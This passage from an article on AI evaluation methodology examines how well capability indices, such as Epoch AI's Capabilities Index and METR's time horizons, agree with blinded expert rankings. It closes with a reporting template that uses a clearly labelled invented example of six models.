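The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$:

$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

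Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A program estimates all three from a large table of results, which is mostly empty because few models have been run on every benchmark. The scale is arbitrary and is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

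The method is fitted only to benchmark results, so its agreement with human judgment needs a separate test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They write that its rankings "broadly match user experience", citing GPT-5's placement above the older o3. In a blog post about the paper, Ho and colleagues add that the ranking fits their own intuitions from evaluating and using the models. They knew the models' names, so this is not a blinded human ranking. Sorting by release date would also put GPT-5 ahead of o3.

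Ho and colleagues checked their index statistically against METR's time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long people need for each task in a set, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a line predicting the logarithm of the time horizon from the index on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.85$). The median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath reached 97%, but on only about ten models, and Ho and colleagues point out that high correlations are easy to get with so few.

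The 85% is good evidence that the index summarizes test results well. It's weaker evidence about expert opinion, because the time horizon is also a test result, and both measures rise steadily with release date. A comparison with release date alone would show how much the index adds.

A single score per model also hides the model's particular strengths and weaknesses. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted, but they did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Programmers could therefore rank Claude models higher than the index does, while geographers could rank them lower.

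A blinded test would be most useful among models with similar scores, since experts would almost certainly prefer GPT-5 to GPT-4. In the 2025 estimates, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is roughly four months of progress at the frontier. The test could show whether experts who can't see the names would also rank the small o3-mini, which scored 2.29, above the much larger Claude Opus 4, which scored 2.26. With about 20 such models and an expected rho of 0.8, the lower end of the interval would be near 0.5.

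A cheaper test could use existing human data. Epoch AI leaves leaderboards with Elo scores, such as WebDev Arena, out of its index because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. The human votes behind those leaderboards are therefore independent of the index, and anyone could compare the two rankings. However, the voters aren't a chosen expert panel, and WebDev Arena covers only web development.

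#### METR's measures

METR's time horizon uses human working times to set the difficulty of tasks, but the result is not a human ranking of models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined the link between time and difficulty with 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. A model can therefore move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

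This affects the gaps between models more than their order, so correcting for it would change the 85% above but hardly affect a rank correlation. Fithian recommends reading time horizons together with plots showing how well human time predicts difficulty for AI.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, includes another index, the MCI, and a set of robustness checks. Such checks can show that an index stays stable when its makers change their assumptions, but testing whether experts would rank the models the same way requires a separate panel.

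According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has also had its own researchers score new AI evaluations designed by models, and the researchers considered none of them useful. This result indicates how good the models are at the task, but it can't validate a ranking. If every model gets the same verdict, the human ranks don't vary and rho is undefined. To compare models on such a task, judges would need a finer scale that separates a nearly useful evaluation from a hopeless one.

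### A reporting template

Many of the difficulties above came from missing details, most of which would have taken a sentence each to supply. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends, among other things, that benchmark developers define what they measure, compare models with statistical methods, analyze errors and justify the claim that the test measures what it should. The template below applies the same ideas to a check against human rankings. Its last column is filled in for the example of models A to F, with invented details where the example had none.

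| Part | What to report | Models A to F |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The capability, and the decision the metric will support | Help with data analysis; choosing among current models |
| Models | Exact versions and settings, developers, and how the team chose them | Six models from five developers, one setting each; list fixed before any scoring |
| Items | Number and source, for the metric and for the judges | 400 tasks for the metric; 20 similar tasks, the same for every expert |
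| Judges | Number, expertise, and any part in building the metric | Three statisticians with no part in it |
| Question | What the judges compared, in what format, with what rule for ties | Each used every model for two days, then ranked all six for usefulness; ties allowed |
| Blinding | What judges and developers couldn't see, and how well it worked | Judges saw only codes and no scores; they later identified 5 of 18 codes correctly, against 3 expected by chance |
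| Agreement among judges | A coefficient, and the pairs they disagreed on | Average rho 0.70; split two to one on 5 of 15 pairs, including A–B and E–F |
| Tuning | When the team froze the metric, and how many versions it tried | Frozen before the team saw the experts' ranking; one version tried |
| Rankings | Both, in full | Experts: A, B, C, D, E, F. Metric: B, A, C, D, F, E |
| Main result | The coefficient chosen in advance, and the pairs ordered alike | Spearman's rho 0.886; 13 of 15 pairs |
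| Chance | Exact permutation test | p = 0.033, two-sided |
| Uncertainty | Interval, method, and what it covers | About 0.07 to 0.99 by Bonett and Wright's formula, for other models like these |
| Influence | Result without each model in turn | Rho between 0.80 and 0.90 |
| Baseline | The same coefficient for release date or size, and a test of the difference | Release date, newest first, ranks A to F as 3, 1, 2, 5, 4, 6; rho 0.771; difference not significant (p = 0.28, Williams' test, one-sided) |
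| Changes | Departures from the plan | None |

The baseline row shows that release date reaches a rho of 0.771 on the same six models, which makes the metric's 0.886 less impressive.

The team should end with a claim that these entries can support, and put it in the abstract as well as the results:

On six current models, the metric ordered 13 of the 15 pairs the same way as a panel of three blinded experts (rho = 0.886, exact p = 0.033). This is evidence that the metric is related to the experts' judgment of usefulness in data analysis. Six models are too few to show how strong that relationship is, or that the metric ranks models better than their release dates do.
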